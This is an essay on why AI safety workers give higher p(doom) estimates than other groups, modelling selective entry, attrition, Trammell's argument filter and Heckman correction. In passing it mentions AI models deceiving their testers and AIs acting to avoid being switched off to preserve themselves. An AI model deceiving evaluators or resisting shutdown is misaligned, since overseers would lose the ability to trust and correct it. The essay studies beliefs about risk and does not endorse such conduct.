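# Selection, attrition and evaporative cooling in the AI safety field's beliefs about risk

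## The risk estimates in question and what can move a group's average

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy work that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many people in the field believe that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. They often express this belief as a number called p(doom), which is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term started as shorthand on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, and newspapers began using it in 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

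Risk estimates differ a lot between groups. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (existential risk), conducted in February 2026, found a median of 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed machine learning authors in 2023, found a median of 5%. Superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, have usually given estimates below 5%.

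People who study the danger full time may know more about it. But people who think AI is very dangerous may also be the ones who take up the work, while those who come to think it less dangerous leave. If so, the field's average can be high, and can even rise, without anyone still in the field having reasoned badly or changed their mind.

### What the number refers to

These figures are hard to compare because people use p(doom) to mean different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a guide for general readers, says some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists other meanings: the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that everyone dies soon after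 AGI arrives, assuming it does. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any work a human can.) King wanted people who work on the risk to stop using the term.

A risk estimate depends on the date it covers as much as on the event. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* at the Effective Altruism Forum noted that one person can hold both a high estimate and a low one without contradiction. Someone who thinks that today's language models will never become AGI, but that real AGI would be hard to align with human aims, may give a high number for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

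*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out estimates published in 2023 by Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI was 20%, with 11 points from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years was 46%, which adds together the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other deaths and a further 15% for things like a permanent dystopia. Any of the three totals could pass as Christiano's p(doom), and the largest is more than twice the smallest.

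Assumptions about the pace of AI progress widen the range further. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. Their median estimates were 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1% and 10% if it is rapid. The medians therefore range from 0.08% to 10% within the same panel.

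Asking about a different event can even change which group looks more worried. The same researchers also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 70% against the experts' 62%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people concerned about AI and people sceptical of the danger. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by roughly 20 percentage points. The gap was narrower on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, to which the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

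Wording probably explains little of the gap between 25% and 5%. The safety leaders estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", where disempowerment means, roughly, that humans lose any real say over their future. The machine learning authors estimated the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" with no deadline. Leaving out the deadline should have raised their estimate, though the word "severe" may have lowered it a little. When Grace and colleagues gave other authors a version limited to the next 100 years, the median was again 5%. A version about humans failing to control advanced AI got 10%, which is odd because loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome.

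The superforecasters' best-known figure, by contrast, covers only extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 humans left alive. In the February survey, one safety leader put the chance of extinction itself below 10%, with a significant additional chance of permanent disempowerment. Some of the gap between the leaders' and the superforecasters' estimates therefore arises because they describe different events.

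### Who counts as the field

The AI safety field consists of people whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI, whether in AI companies, non-profits, universities or government. No licence or register defines membership, and other definitions include different people. In one question, Grace and colleagues described AI safety research as any research that aims mainly to minimize the risks of AI rather than to improve what it can do, and one version listed measuring bias in AI models as an example. That definition includes someone who audits hiring software for bias, who may never have thought about extinction.

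The February 2026 survey sampled a much narrower group. Its 59 respondents had all signed up for a summit on existential risk, and the organisers warned that such a sample probably leans towards people who already think the risk is worth devoting their careers to. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas, which the commenter guessed covers about 30% of thinking on AI safety, and had then presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the field's money and staff.) An organiser replied that the summit was selective but that its attendees disagreed widely. Another commenter listed clusters with different outlooks, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the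 Pause AI campaign and academic machine learning. A third pointed to people who worry about the present-day harms of AI and doubt that AGI is close, who tend to call themselves AI ethicists and do not go to summits on existential security.

Adding these people would push the average in different directions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a figure above 95%, so adding more people who share his school of thought would raise the average. Adding more academics and ethicists would probably lower it.

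The field's membership also changes over time, and the meaning of p(doom) may change with it. A commenter on *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* argued that the field's founders were unusually concerned about the far future, and that the people who arrived after ChatGPT cared more about the near future and started using p(doom) in another sense. If so, part of any shift in the field's average could come from newcomers answering a different question.

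### Five ways to get a gap

If two surveys use the same wording and define the field the same way, and safety workers still give much higher risk estimates than everyone else, at least five processes could explain the gap. Several could operate at once.

- Better evidence. A researcher watches a model deceive its testers, and raises an estimate from 5% to 15%.
- Selective entry. Two students hear the same lecture on AI risk, and the one who comes out at 30% applies for a job in AI safety while the one who comes out at 1% goes into banking.
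- Selective exit. Four members of a team hold 40% and one holds 5%, which makes a mean of 33%, until the one at 5% resigns and the mean becomes 40%.
- Peer influence. A new employee arrives at 10%, spends a year among colleagues who hold 50%, and ends up at 30%.
- Incentives. The director of a charity that raises money to prevent extinction finds it hard to conclude, and harder still to announce, that the chance is 0.1%.

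Selection effects are differences between a group and the wider population that arise from who enters, who stays or, in surveys, who answers. Selective entry and selective exit are both selection effects. Only 15% of the machine learning authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey, and if worried authors were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate the profession's worry. Departure from a group is also called attrition, a word researchers also use when people drop out of a study that follows the same individuals over time. Evaporative cooling is a special case of selective exit in which a shock drives out the least convinced members and leaves a more extreme group behind.

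Better evidence, peer influence and incentives work differently, because each can change what an individual thinks. Peer influence can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said in 2024 that his independent impression would put the risk above 50%, but he gave 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Incentives produce incentive-driven belief, meaning an estimate that a person holds or states partly because it serves their income, career or standing. Someone who says 20% may privately think 2%, or may have come to believe the 20%. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, explains the fears of well-informed people in this way, citing the rewards for doomsaying.

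Selective entry can have a large effect even before anyone is hired. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had simply chosen to attend an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the 2023 author survey. Before the event began, their median answer was already in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% in the author survey. The paper lists other possible reasons for the difference, including a change to the wording, answers in bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

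Better evidence and selective entry are especially hard to distinguish using a single survey. Among the machine learning authors, those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. More thought presumably improves forecasts, but Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about a subject because it already worries them.

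### The argument over Tetlock's forecasters

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 shows how easily people confuse these processes. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting accuracy, had helped to organise a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The opening post of the forum thread, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, gave the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38%, about a tenth of the AI experts' figure, and concluded that everybody should revise their views.

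One participant replied that AI safety workers have "a giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger, and that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become experts in it. Another agreed that selection was plausible, since maybe only people with a p(doom) above 1% bother to become safety researchers, but said that any forecasters above 1% might already have left forecasting for safety work. This participant rejected the point about incentives, saying that someone who wanted to be rich and famous could find a thousand better careers. The reply was that safety researchers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high.

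(There was some doubt about whether any of this fitted the tournament. Someone objected that its AI experts were not, for the most part, safety workers, and then became less sure. Someone else noted that 42% of the experts had been to effective altruism meetups, against 9% of the superforecasters.)

The participants made three separate claims, and a remedy for one does nothing for the other two. If only people who put the risk above 1% become safety researchers, the sample is biased. Surveying people before they choose a career would fix this, as would surveying everyone who has worked through the arguments, including those who went into other work. Rewarding today's safety researchers for accuracy would not help much, because they may already be reporting what they think.

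If safety researchers' jobs depend on the risk being high, their answers are suspect even if the sample is representative. Researchers could use anonymous surveys to detect people who shade what they say in public, but to detect people who have convinced themselves, they would need to check whether estimates change when a person's income stops depending on them. The claim of financial bias also needs its own evidence, because similar claims are easy to make about other groups. Another participant observed that AI developers profit from playing the danger down, and that the same argument could be made about people who work on nuclear war or climate change. A third doubted the premise because people in AI safety organisations tend to have skills that other employers want.

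If worried forecasters have left forecasting, the number that needs correcting is the low one. Somebody would have to trace former forecasters who now work in AI safety and put their estimates back into the forecasters' pool. Nobody in the thread had a count. The tournament had 88 superforecasters, so it would probably take dozens of missing people, rather than a handful, to lift their median from 0.38% to several per cent. Nor have all the worried forecasters gone: one participant cited Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. (A takeover is not extinction, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

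Selection makes a headcount weaker evidence, but neither of the claims about selection shows that anyone's estimate is wrong. People who buy flood insurance think floods are more likely than their neighbours do, and some of them think so because they have read the flood map. If a person must hold a p(doom) above 10% to get into a room, then learning that all fifty people in the room hold one is no evidence about whether they are right. The only way to find out is to examine the reasons that persuaded them.

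Selection also affects the groups with lower estimates, so neither is a neutral baseline for measuring how much higher the safety field's estimates are. Machine learning authors chose careers building AI, which someone who put the chance of extinction at 50% might well have refused to do. Superforecasters earned that title on short-range questions with checkable answers, and people who enjoy such questions may differ from others in how they treat a danger with no precedent.

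## The arithmetic of self-selected groups

A simple model shows how far selective entry alone could raise the field's average estimate above the public's. It has three inputs: the public's typical estimate, how much estimates vary, and the level of worry at which a person joins the field.

### A threshold for joining

The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is a person's p(doom). An estimate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20 and 5% has −2.94. Risk estimates cluster near zero and trail off towards 100%, so a bell curve fits them badly. Log-odds can take any value, and a bell curve is a more reasonable guess for their distribution.

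Assume, then, that log-odds in the wider population follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that people join the field only if their log-odds exceed a threshold t. The distance from the population mean to the threshold, in standard deviations, is

a = (t − μ)/σ

The share of people who qualify is 1 − Φ(a), where Φ(a) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a. Cutting off everyone below the threshold leaves a group whose mean log-odds are

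μ + σφ(a)/(1 − Φ(a))

where φ(a) is the height of the curve at a. This is the mean of a truncated normal distribution. The fraction φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), which statisticians call the inverse Mills ratio, is the number of standard deviations that selection adds to the average.

Suppose the population median is 5%, the figure the machine learning authors gave, and the joining threshold is 10%. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 1.5 in log-odds, which puts about two-thirds of people between 1% and 19%. (The threshold and standard deviation are invented.) Then μ is −2.94, t is −2.20 and a is 0.50. About 31% of a bell curve lies above 0.50, so 31% of people qualify. The inverse Mills ratio is 0.352/0.309, or 1.14, so the joiners' mean log-odds are −2.94 + 1.5 × 1.14 = −1.23, which is 23% as a probability.

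Surveys usually report medians, and the joiners' median is a little lower. Half of the 31% who qualify, or 15.5% of the population, lie above it. The median is therefore 1.02 standard deviations above the population mean, at log-odds of −1.42, or 19%. The plain average of the joiners' percentages is higher, at about 25%, because a few very high estimates pull it up. So the field's median is nearly four times the population's, even though every member still holds the estimate they had before joining.

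The next table changes one input at a time.

| Population median | Standard deviation | Joining threshold | Share who qualify | Joiners' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 10% | 31% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1% | 86% | 6% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 25% | 11% | 37% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 10% | 23% | 15% |
| 5% | 2.0 | 10% | 35% | 25% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 10% | 50% | 23% |

The result depends most on the threshold. The 1% threshold that one participant suggested in the forum argument about Tetlock's forecasters has little effect with these inputs: it excludes 14% of people and raises the median from 5% to 6%. Raising the median from the machine learning authors' 5% to the safety leaders' 25% would take a threshold of about 14%, which 22% of people would pass. That seems a believable level of worry for someone choosing a career around the problem. But some choice of threshold will reproduce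 almost any gap, so the match isn't evidence that selection produced this one.

A tenfold increase in the population median, from 1% to 10%, raises the joiners' median only from 15% to 23%, because the threshold sets the lowest estimate in the group and most people who pass it are not far above it. An outsider who knows only what the field's members think can therefore infer little about what everyone else thinks.

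### A gradual threshold

A sharp threshold at 10% is unrealistic, because people also care about salary, location, whether their friends do the work and whether anyone will hire them. The model can combine these factors into a single push towards or away from the work, drawn from a second bell curve that is independent of p(doom) and has standard deviation τ. If τ is also 1.5, the chance of joining is about 5% for someone with a p(doom) of 1%, 50% for someone at 10% and 93% for someone at 50%.

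The joiners' mean log-odds are now

μ + (σ²/s)φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a))

where s = √(σ² + τ²) and a = (t − μ)/s. With the original inputs, s is 2.12 and a is 0.35. The share who join rises to 36%, and their median falls from 19% to 13%. The field is still well above the population, but it now has some members at 2% or 3%, so finding such people in a survey would rule out the sharp threshold without ruling out selection.

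The field's mix of estimates depends only on people's relative chances of joining, such as how much more likely someone whose estimate is 50% is to join than someone whose estimate is 1%. Far less than 36% of the population works in AI safety, but if everyone's chance of joining were a thousand times smaller, the field would be a thousand times smaller and its mix of estimates would be the same.

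Both versions have only one filter. When people must accept several arguments in turn before they see AI safety as worth their time, some doubters drop out at each argument.

### Members who leave

Departures can raise a group's mean p(doom). If five colleagues have p(doom)s of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%, their mean is 30%. If the two least worried resign, the mean rises to 45%, even though the remaining three haven't learned anything or changed their minds.

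Then the colleague at 75% resigns too, perhaps because the organization seems complacent. The remaining two estimates are 20% and 40%, so the mean is 30% again. Someone who looked only at the mean would miss that the group has lost three of its five members and that the range of its estimates has shrunk from 70 points to 20.

The choice of average matters even in this simple case. The median goes from 20% to 40% to 30%, and an average taken in log-odds goes from 24% to 44% to 29%, so neither returns to where it began. Losing people from both ends leaves an average unchanged only if the losses balance on the scale in use.

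### The Price equation

Real groups lose people, gain people and change their minds all at once. George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, derived an equation in the 1970s that separates some of these effects. It splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to some individuals leaving more offspring than others and a part due to offspring differing from their parents. For a group with members who stay or leave, it becomes

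change in mean = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a member's estimate at the start, and Δz is the change in that estimate by the end. w is 1 for a member who stays and 0 for one who leaves, so its average, w̄, is the share who stay. Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together, and E is the average over everyone present at the start.

The first term, the stayers' mean starting estimate minus the whole group's, measures differential retention. The second, the average shift among the stayers, measures within-person change.

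When the two least worried of the five colleagues leave, w is 1 for each person who stays and 0 for each who leaves, so its average, w̄, is 3/5. With z as each person's risk estimate in percent, the average of wz is (20 + 40 + 75)/5 = 27. The product of the separate averages is 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the covariance is 27 − 18 = 9. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 15 percentage points, which is the entire rise in the group's average estimate from 30% to 45%.

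If the three who stay each become 5 points *less* worried over the same year, they end at 15%, 35% and 70%. The retention term is still +15 and the within-person term is −5, so the group's mean rises from 30% to 40% even though everyone who stayed lowered their estimate.

Newcomers need a third term, since Price's equation in this form follows only people who were there at the start. If newcomers make up a share e of the final group, the term is

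e × (newcomers' mean − stayers' mean at the end)

Two people join the three stayers, with estimates of 10% and 20%. They make up 40% of the new group, and their mean is 25 points below the stayers', so they lower the group's mean by 10 points. The departures, changes of mind and arrivals therefore cancel out (15 − 5 − 10 = 0), and surveys at the start and end would both show five people with a mean of 30%.

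The terms appear to have opposite signs among professional philosophers. The PhilPapers surveys asked philosophers about their views in 2009 and 2020. Across comparable sets of mostly highly ranked departments, the share who accepted or leaned towards a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience) rose from 71.1% to 74.8%. Among people who answered both surveys, it fell from 73.9% to 71.5%. These shifts are small, and chance or a change in who replied could account for some of them. Taken at face value, they mean that turnover raised the share by more than continuing members' changes of mind lowered it.

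The equation counts changes of mind only among people who stay, a weakness that matters a lot for AI safety. If the colleague at 40% in the original group of five decides that the risk is only 5% and resigns before being asked again, the records will show a departure from someone at 40%. The remaining four have a mean of 27.5%, the retention term is −2.5, and the within-person term is zero.

Surveying the group just before the resignation would produce a very different account. The change of mind first lowers the group's mean by 7 points, from 30% to 23%. The departure then raises it by 4.5 points, because the person leaving is now one of the least worried. The overall change is still −2.5 points, but the first account attributed all of it to a worried person leaving, with no changes of mind. To estimate these terms for a real field, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly,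 including after they leave.

### When selection misleads and when it informs

None of this arithmetic determines whether the joiners' 19% is too high. That depends on why people's estimates differed in the first place.

They may all have read the same papers and differ only in how pessimistic they are by temperament. If the papers support 5%, the 10% threshold selects only people whose estimates are too high. Their median of 19% is then about four times too high, and surveying more of them will not correct the error.

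Estimates of risk may instead differ because people have seen different evidence. For example, a researcher might watch a model deceive its testers and then move to a safety team. When people join for reasons like this, the team's estimates reflect evidence that outsiders haven't seen, and outsiders who ignore those estimates miss that evidence.

In most fields, differences in belief probably come from a mixture of evidence and error. The joiners' mean log-odds in the sharp-threshold example are 1.71 above the population's. If half of the variance in log-odds comes from real evidence and half from independent error, then on average half of that excess, 0.85, rests on evidence. Without the errors, the joiners' average would correspond to 11% rather than 23%. This correction is easy once the proportions are known, but no survey of p(doom) can supply them, because a gloomy person and a well-informed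 person can both answer 20%.

Even when the evidence is good, the people who join a group hold a one-sided selection of it. Suppose a hundred inspectors each examine one joint of a bridge, and the thirty who find a crack join a campaign to close it. The cracks may be real, but the other seventy reports matter too, and the inspectors who made them aren't in the campaign. Those reports offer little reassurance if one broken joint can bring the bridge down, but a good deal if inspectors often mistake scratches for cracks. Similarly, some people think a single serious failure of control over AI could be fatal, while others expect many chances to notice and recover.

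The people who stay out are also a skewed sample. In the sharp-threshold example, the 69% who do not qualify have a median p(doom) of 2.8%, below the population's 5%. The joiners' median is therefore about seven times the non-joiners' but only about four times the population's. If a field is tiny, leaving out its members hardly changes the public's median. But critics usually compare safety researchers with another profession, which has its own filter, rather than with the whole public. If people were willing to build AI only when their p(doom) was below 10%, the builders' median would also be 2.8%, and the two professions' medians would differ about sevenfold even though both groups came from the same population.

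### Heckman's correction

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a method for estimating what a whole population is like from a self-selected sample. The standard example is wages, which economists can observe only for people who have jobs. People without jobs might have earned less, or might have turned down offers that others would accept.

In the first step of Heckman's two-step procedure, the researcher uses data on people inside and outside the sample to model each person's chance of being in it. That chance determines each participant's inverse Mills ratio, the same quantity as in the threshold model. The ratio is large for people who were unlikely to be in the sample and close to zero for people who were almost certain to be. The researcher then regresses the outcome (wages, or p(doom) in log-odds) on the relevant characteristics and this ratio. If unlikely participants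 give unusually high answers, the coefficient on the ratio is positive. Subtracting the ratio's contribution gives an estimate for the population.

The method would suit survey non-response rather well. A surveyor could offer a small payment to half of a list of researchers and a large payment to the other half, chosen at random. Say 10% of the first half reply and their average log-odds correspond to 12%, while 40% of the second half reply and theirs correspond to 8%. The money presumably has no effect on anyone's p(doom), so the lower figure suggests that worried people are readier to answer for little reward. The inverse Mills ratios for response rates of 10% and 40% are 1.75 and 0.97. Drawing a straight line through the two averages and extending it to a ratio of zero, where everybody replies, gives an estimate of 4.8% for the whole list. (All the numbers here are hypothetical.)

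The payment is essential because Heckman's correction needs a variable that affects whether people enter the sample but is otherwise unrelated to what they believe. Such a variable is hard to find for careers in AI safety. Living near San Francisco makes it easier to take a safety job, but it also makes a person more likely to have heard the arguments about AI risk socially. A randomly awarded place on a training programme would be better, but the programme might itself change people's beliefs.

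The researcher also needs some information about people who stayed out, and has to assume that the unmeasured influences on joining and on belief jointly follow a bell curve. If they don't, the corrected figure can be badly wrong. In the payment example, nothing in the data confirms that the line stays straight between a 40% response and a 100% response. Without a variable like the payment, the correction depends only on the curvature of the inverse Mills ratio, and small errors in the assumptions can have a larger effect than the correction itself. Even a perfect correction would show only what the population believes about AI risk, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

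### Philosophy of religion as a parallel

People who discount surveys of AI safety researchers sometimes compare them with surveys of philosophers of religion, who mostly believe in God although most philosophers do not. The comparison is useful because the PhilPapers surveys measured belief among both specialists in philosophy of religion and other philosophers. In 2009, 72% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 12% of other philosophers, though there were only 47 specialists. The 2020 survey covered a broader range of departments and found 78% against 17%, the largest gap between specialists and non-specialists on any of its questions. Of all its respondents, 19% were theists.

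For selection alone to turn a profession that is 19% theist into a specialism that is 78% theist, a theist would have to be about 15 times as likely as a non-theist to specialize in religion. An obvious reason for such a large difference is that arguments about God's existence are more interesting to people who think God may exist. Studying the arguments could also produce the gap by persuading people that God exists. The PhilPapers figures don't separate these two explanations.

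De Cruz (2018, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*) asked philosophers of religion about their histories to find out whether religious belief or the study of philosophy came first. The analysis covers 139 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, who answered an invitation on a philosophy mailing list or blog. Of these, 85 were theists, and only 11 of the 85 had once been atheists or agnostics. When asked why they had taken up the subject, 43.9% mentioned their religious upbringing, their religious identity or experience, or both. A third mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions, and only 7.2% wanted to defend or spread their views.

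So for most of the theists, belief seems to have come before the specialism. In the whole sample, 17 people had gone from belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates, and 13 from atheism or agnosticism to belief. That is a net loss of only four believers out of 139, or about 3 percentage points, whereas the gap to be explained is a higher rate of theism among the specialists. Selective entry explains that gap much better than persuasion does.

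The survey does have the weakness that affected the five colleagues, because it reached only people who were still working in philosophy of religion. It would have missed someone who lost their faith and moved to the philosophy of physics, so the true number of people who lost their faith could be higher. The respondents were also recalling their motives years later, and De Cruz suspects that philosophers, who like to think that argument guides them, understate the influence of upbringing.

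De Cruz argues that learning about this self-selection does not alone give the specialists a reason to become less confident. A Christian who realizes that a religious childhood led to a career in the subject has learned how the interest began, but nothing that makes the arguments worse. De Cruz worries more about the positions that the field neglects. Most philosophers of religion have a western Christian or post-Christian background, and they seldom examine polytheism or Jain ideas about the soul. They are like someone who carefully picks the best of three answers to a puzzle and then discovers that a torn-out page listed 27 more.

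That argument concerns what a specialist should believe after examining the reasons. An outsider who has not examined them is only counting how many specialists hold each view. If theists were 15 times as likely to enter the field, we would expect a majority of about 78% for theism whether or not God exists, so the majority gives the outsider almost no evidence either way.

Many philosophers of religion were believers from childhood, long before they met the arguments they now study. In contrast, people who join AI safety with a p(doom) of 30% usually reached that figure as adults, often from the same reading that led them to the job. Showing that their worry came before their career would therefore show that selection took place, but the worry could still be a response to good evidence.

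## How repeated rounds of argument filter out doubters

The threshold model treats joining the field as one decision, made by people who already have a risk estimate. Most people reach that estimate in stages, perhaps through a news story, then a podcast, then a book and long arguments online, and they can lose interest at any stage. Philip Trammell, an economist, worked out what follows from this in an essay called *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*

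In Trammell's model, someone hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money. The arguments' apparent strength is their true strength plus a random error that averages zero across listeners. Listeners who find the arguments too weak move on, while those who find them strong enough explain what still looks wrong and hear a second round from a believer, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim, because only people who found the early rounds persuasive heard the later ones.

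### A case with five steps

Suppose a thousand people start listening to a five-step argument for a claim. Of the people who hear any given step, 80% accept it, regardless of their views on the other steps. Anyone who rejects a step stops listening.

| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
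| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

Of the 410 people who hear the whole case, 328 (80%) are convinced. If all 1,000 had to hear it, the same 328 would accept all five steps, but they would be only 33% of those who had heard the whole case, because the 590 additional listeners would all be doubters.

If a share q of the remaining listeners accepts each of an argument's n steps and the rest leave, then qⁿ of those who started end up convinced. Among those who hear every step, the share convinced is q, however many steps there are. With ten steps and 80% acceptance at each, 11% of those who started would be convinced, compared with 80% of those who heard the whole argument.

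The example also shows why believers can feel so secure. Someone who left at step 2 rejected a claim that four-fifths of the people who heard it accepted, including all 410 who heard the whole case, even the 82 who rejected the conclusion. Likewise, everyone who got past any of the first four steps thinks the objections to that step fail. The doubters also disagree with one another, since a person who left at step 4 accepted the three steps that others left over. Each step would pass a vote by 80% to 20%, but the whole case would lose by 67% to 33%.

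Machine learning authors seem to stop at different points in the argument. Grace and colleagues showed some of them a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of these, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, which is the step that would lead someone to change jobs.

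The order of the steps matters too. Suppose one of the five is much less plausible than the rest, and only 40% accept it. If it comes last, 410 people hear it and 164 accept it, so 40% of those who hear every step are convinced. If it comes first, 600 people leave immediately, 205 reach the final step and the same 164 are convinced, which is 80% of those who hear every step. Putting the weakest step first doubles the apparent agreement among people who know the whole case and halves the number who examine the last step. Even if nobody intends it, a movement whose opening claim sounds absurd will have fewer critics of its later claims.

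### Which arguments get found

Trammell describes a filter on listeners. Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, has made a separate point about which arguments get made. Sempere thinks a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put as much effort into looking for arguments that it isn't. People who find the case for danger silly are unlikely to spend their careers refuting it.

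If there are 20 good arguments on each side, and people have found 15 for high risk and 5 against, then a fair reader of everything in print will see a three-to-one advantage for high risk that does not exist. Reading more carefully would not help, because nobody has found the missing arguments yet.

Sempere quotes a Samotsvety colleague who compared the situation to that of Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists, all of whom can sincerely feel that they have answered every common objection. The colleague expected that if you stopped departing sceptics and asked for their reasons, the reasons would probably be poor and the AI risk side would have good replies. If the same sceptics had to spend years on the question, their case might be much more competitive. (The colleague also noted that defenders of evolution had built up similar stores of replies to creationists, so having a ready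 answer to everything doesn't mean that a view is wrong.)

Sempere had several reservations about the essay. Putting a feeling of unease into words can turn into rationalizing it. The essay mixed controversial points with obvious ones, and it was largely a reaction to an imperfectly digested worldview from 2016–2019 that perhaps nobody still held. Other Samotsvety members had offered counterpoints. Sempere also wondered whether this way of thinking had made it impossible to learn from arguments about AI itself. This seems a real danger, because anyone who attributes every persuasive argument to selection can never be persuaded. Sempere still took the risk seriously, estimating it at around 10%, and the essay was aimed at estimates of 70% or 80% and above.

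### Do informed people worry more?

People who are worried about AI often say that the more someone knows about the risks, the higher their p(doom). The best evidence on why this might be so comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Academics made up 66% of the respondents, industry staff 16% and safety researchers 9%. Most of the safety researchers had been through the same Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

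The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters overlap a good deal. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

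Clusters like these violate the five-step example's assumption that doubts about different steps are independent. Suppose instead that half the listeners have a 95% chance of accepting each step and the other half have a 65% chance. The average at the first step is still 80%. Now 496 people hear the whole case, 82% of them from the more receptive half, and 445 end up convinced. Agreement among the fully informed rises to 90%, but it would be 44% if everyone had to hear the whole case. When the same people tend to doubt several steps, the informed group looks more united than in the original example, but the filter hides somewhat less disagreement.

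Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, an AI built to cure cancer and one built to make money would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because both would do better if they kept running. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of the idea, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

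Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the familiar group was only about 25 people, and some were presumably safety researchers, who learn these terms at work and agreed with both beliefs far less than everyone else did.

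Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. People may become more worried as they learn the arguments, which would explain the link between knowing the literature and worrying about AI risk. The same link would appear if unconvinced readers gave up before they reached the technical terms, as in Trammell's model, or if people who were already worried were more likely to read the literature. All three explanations also fit the higher estimates that Grace and colleagues got from authors who had thought a lot about the question.

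The explanations differ on what would happen if you taught the sceptics. Suppose that people in the five-step example first meet the term "instrumental convergence" at step 3. Of the 640 who know the term, 328 (51%) are believers, compared with none of the 360 who don't know it. Teaching the term to those 360 would convert nobody, because all of them rejected something at step 1 or step 2, even though the figures make it look as if ignorance explains their doubt.

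When Grace and colleagues asked 671 published machine learning researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field's results give this view a little support, since safety researchers were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than the other experts.

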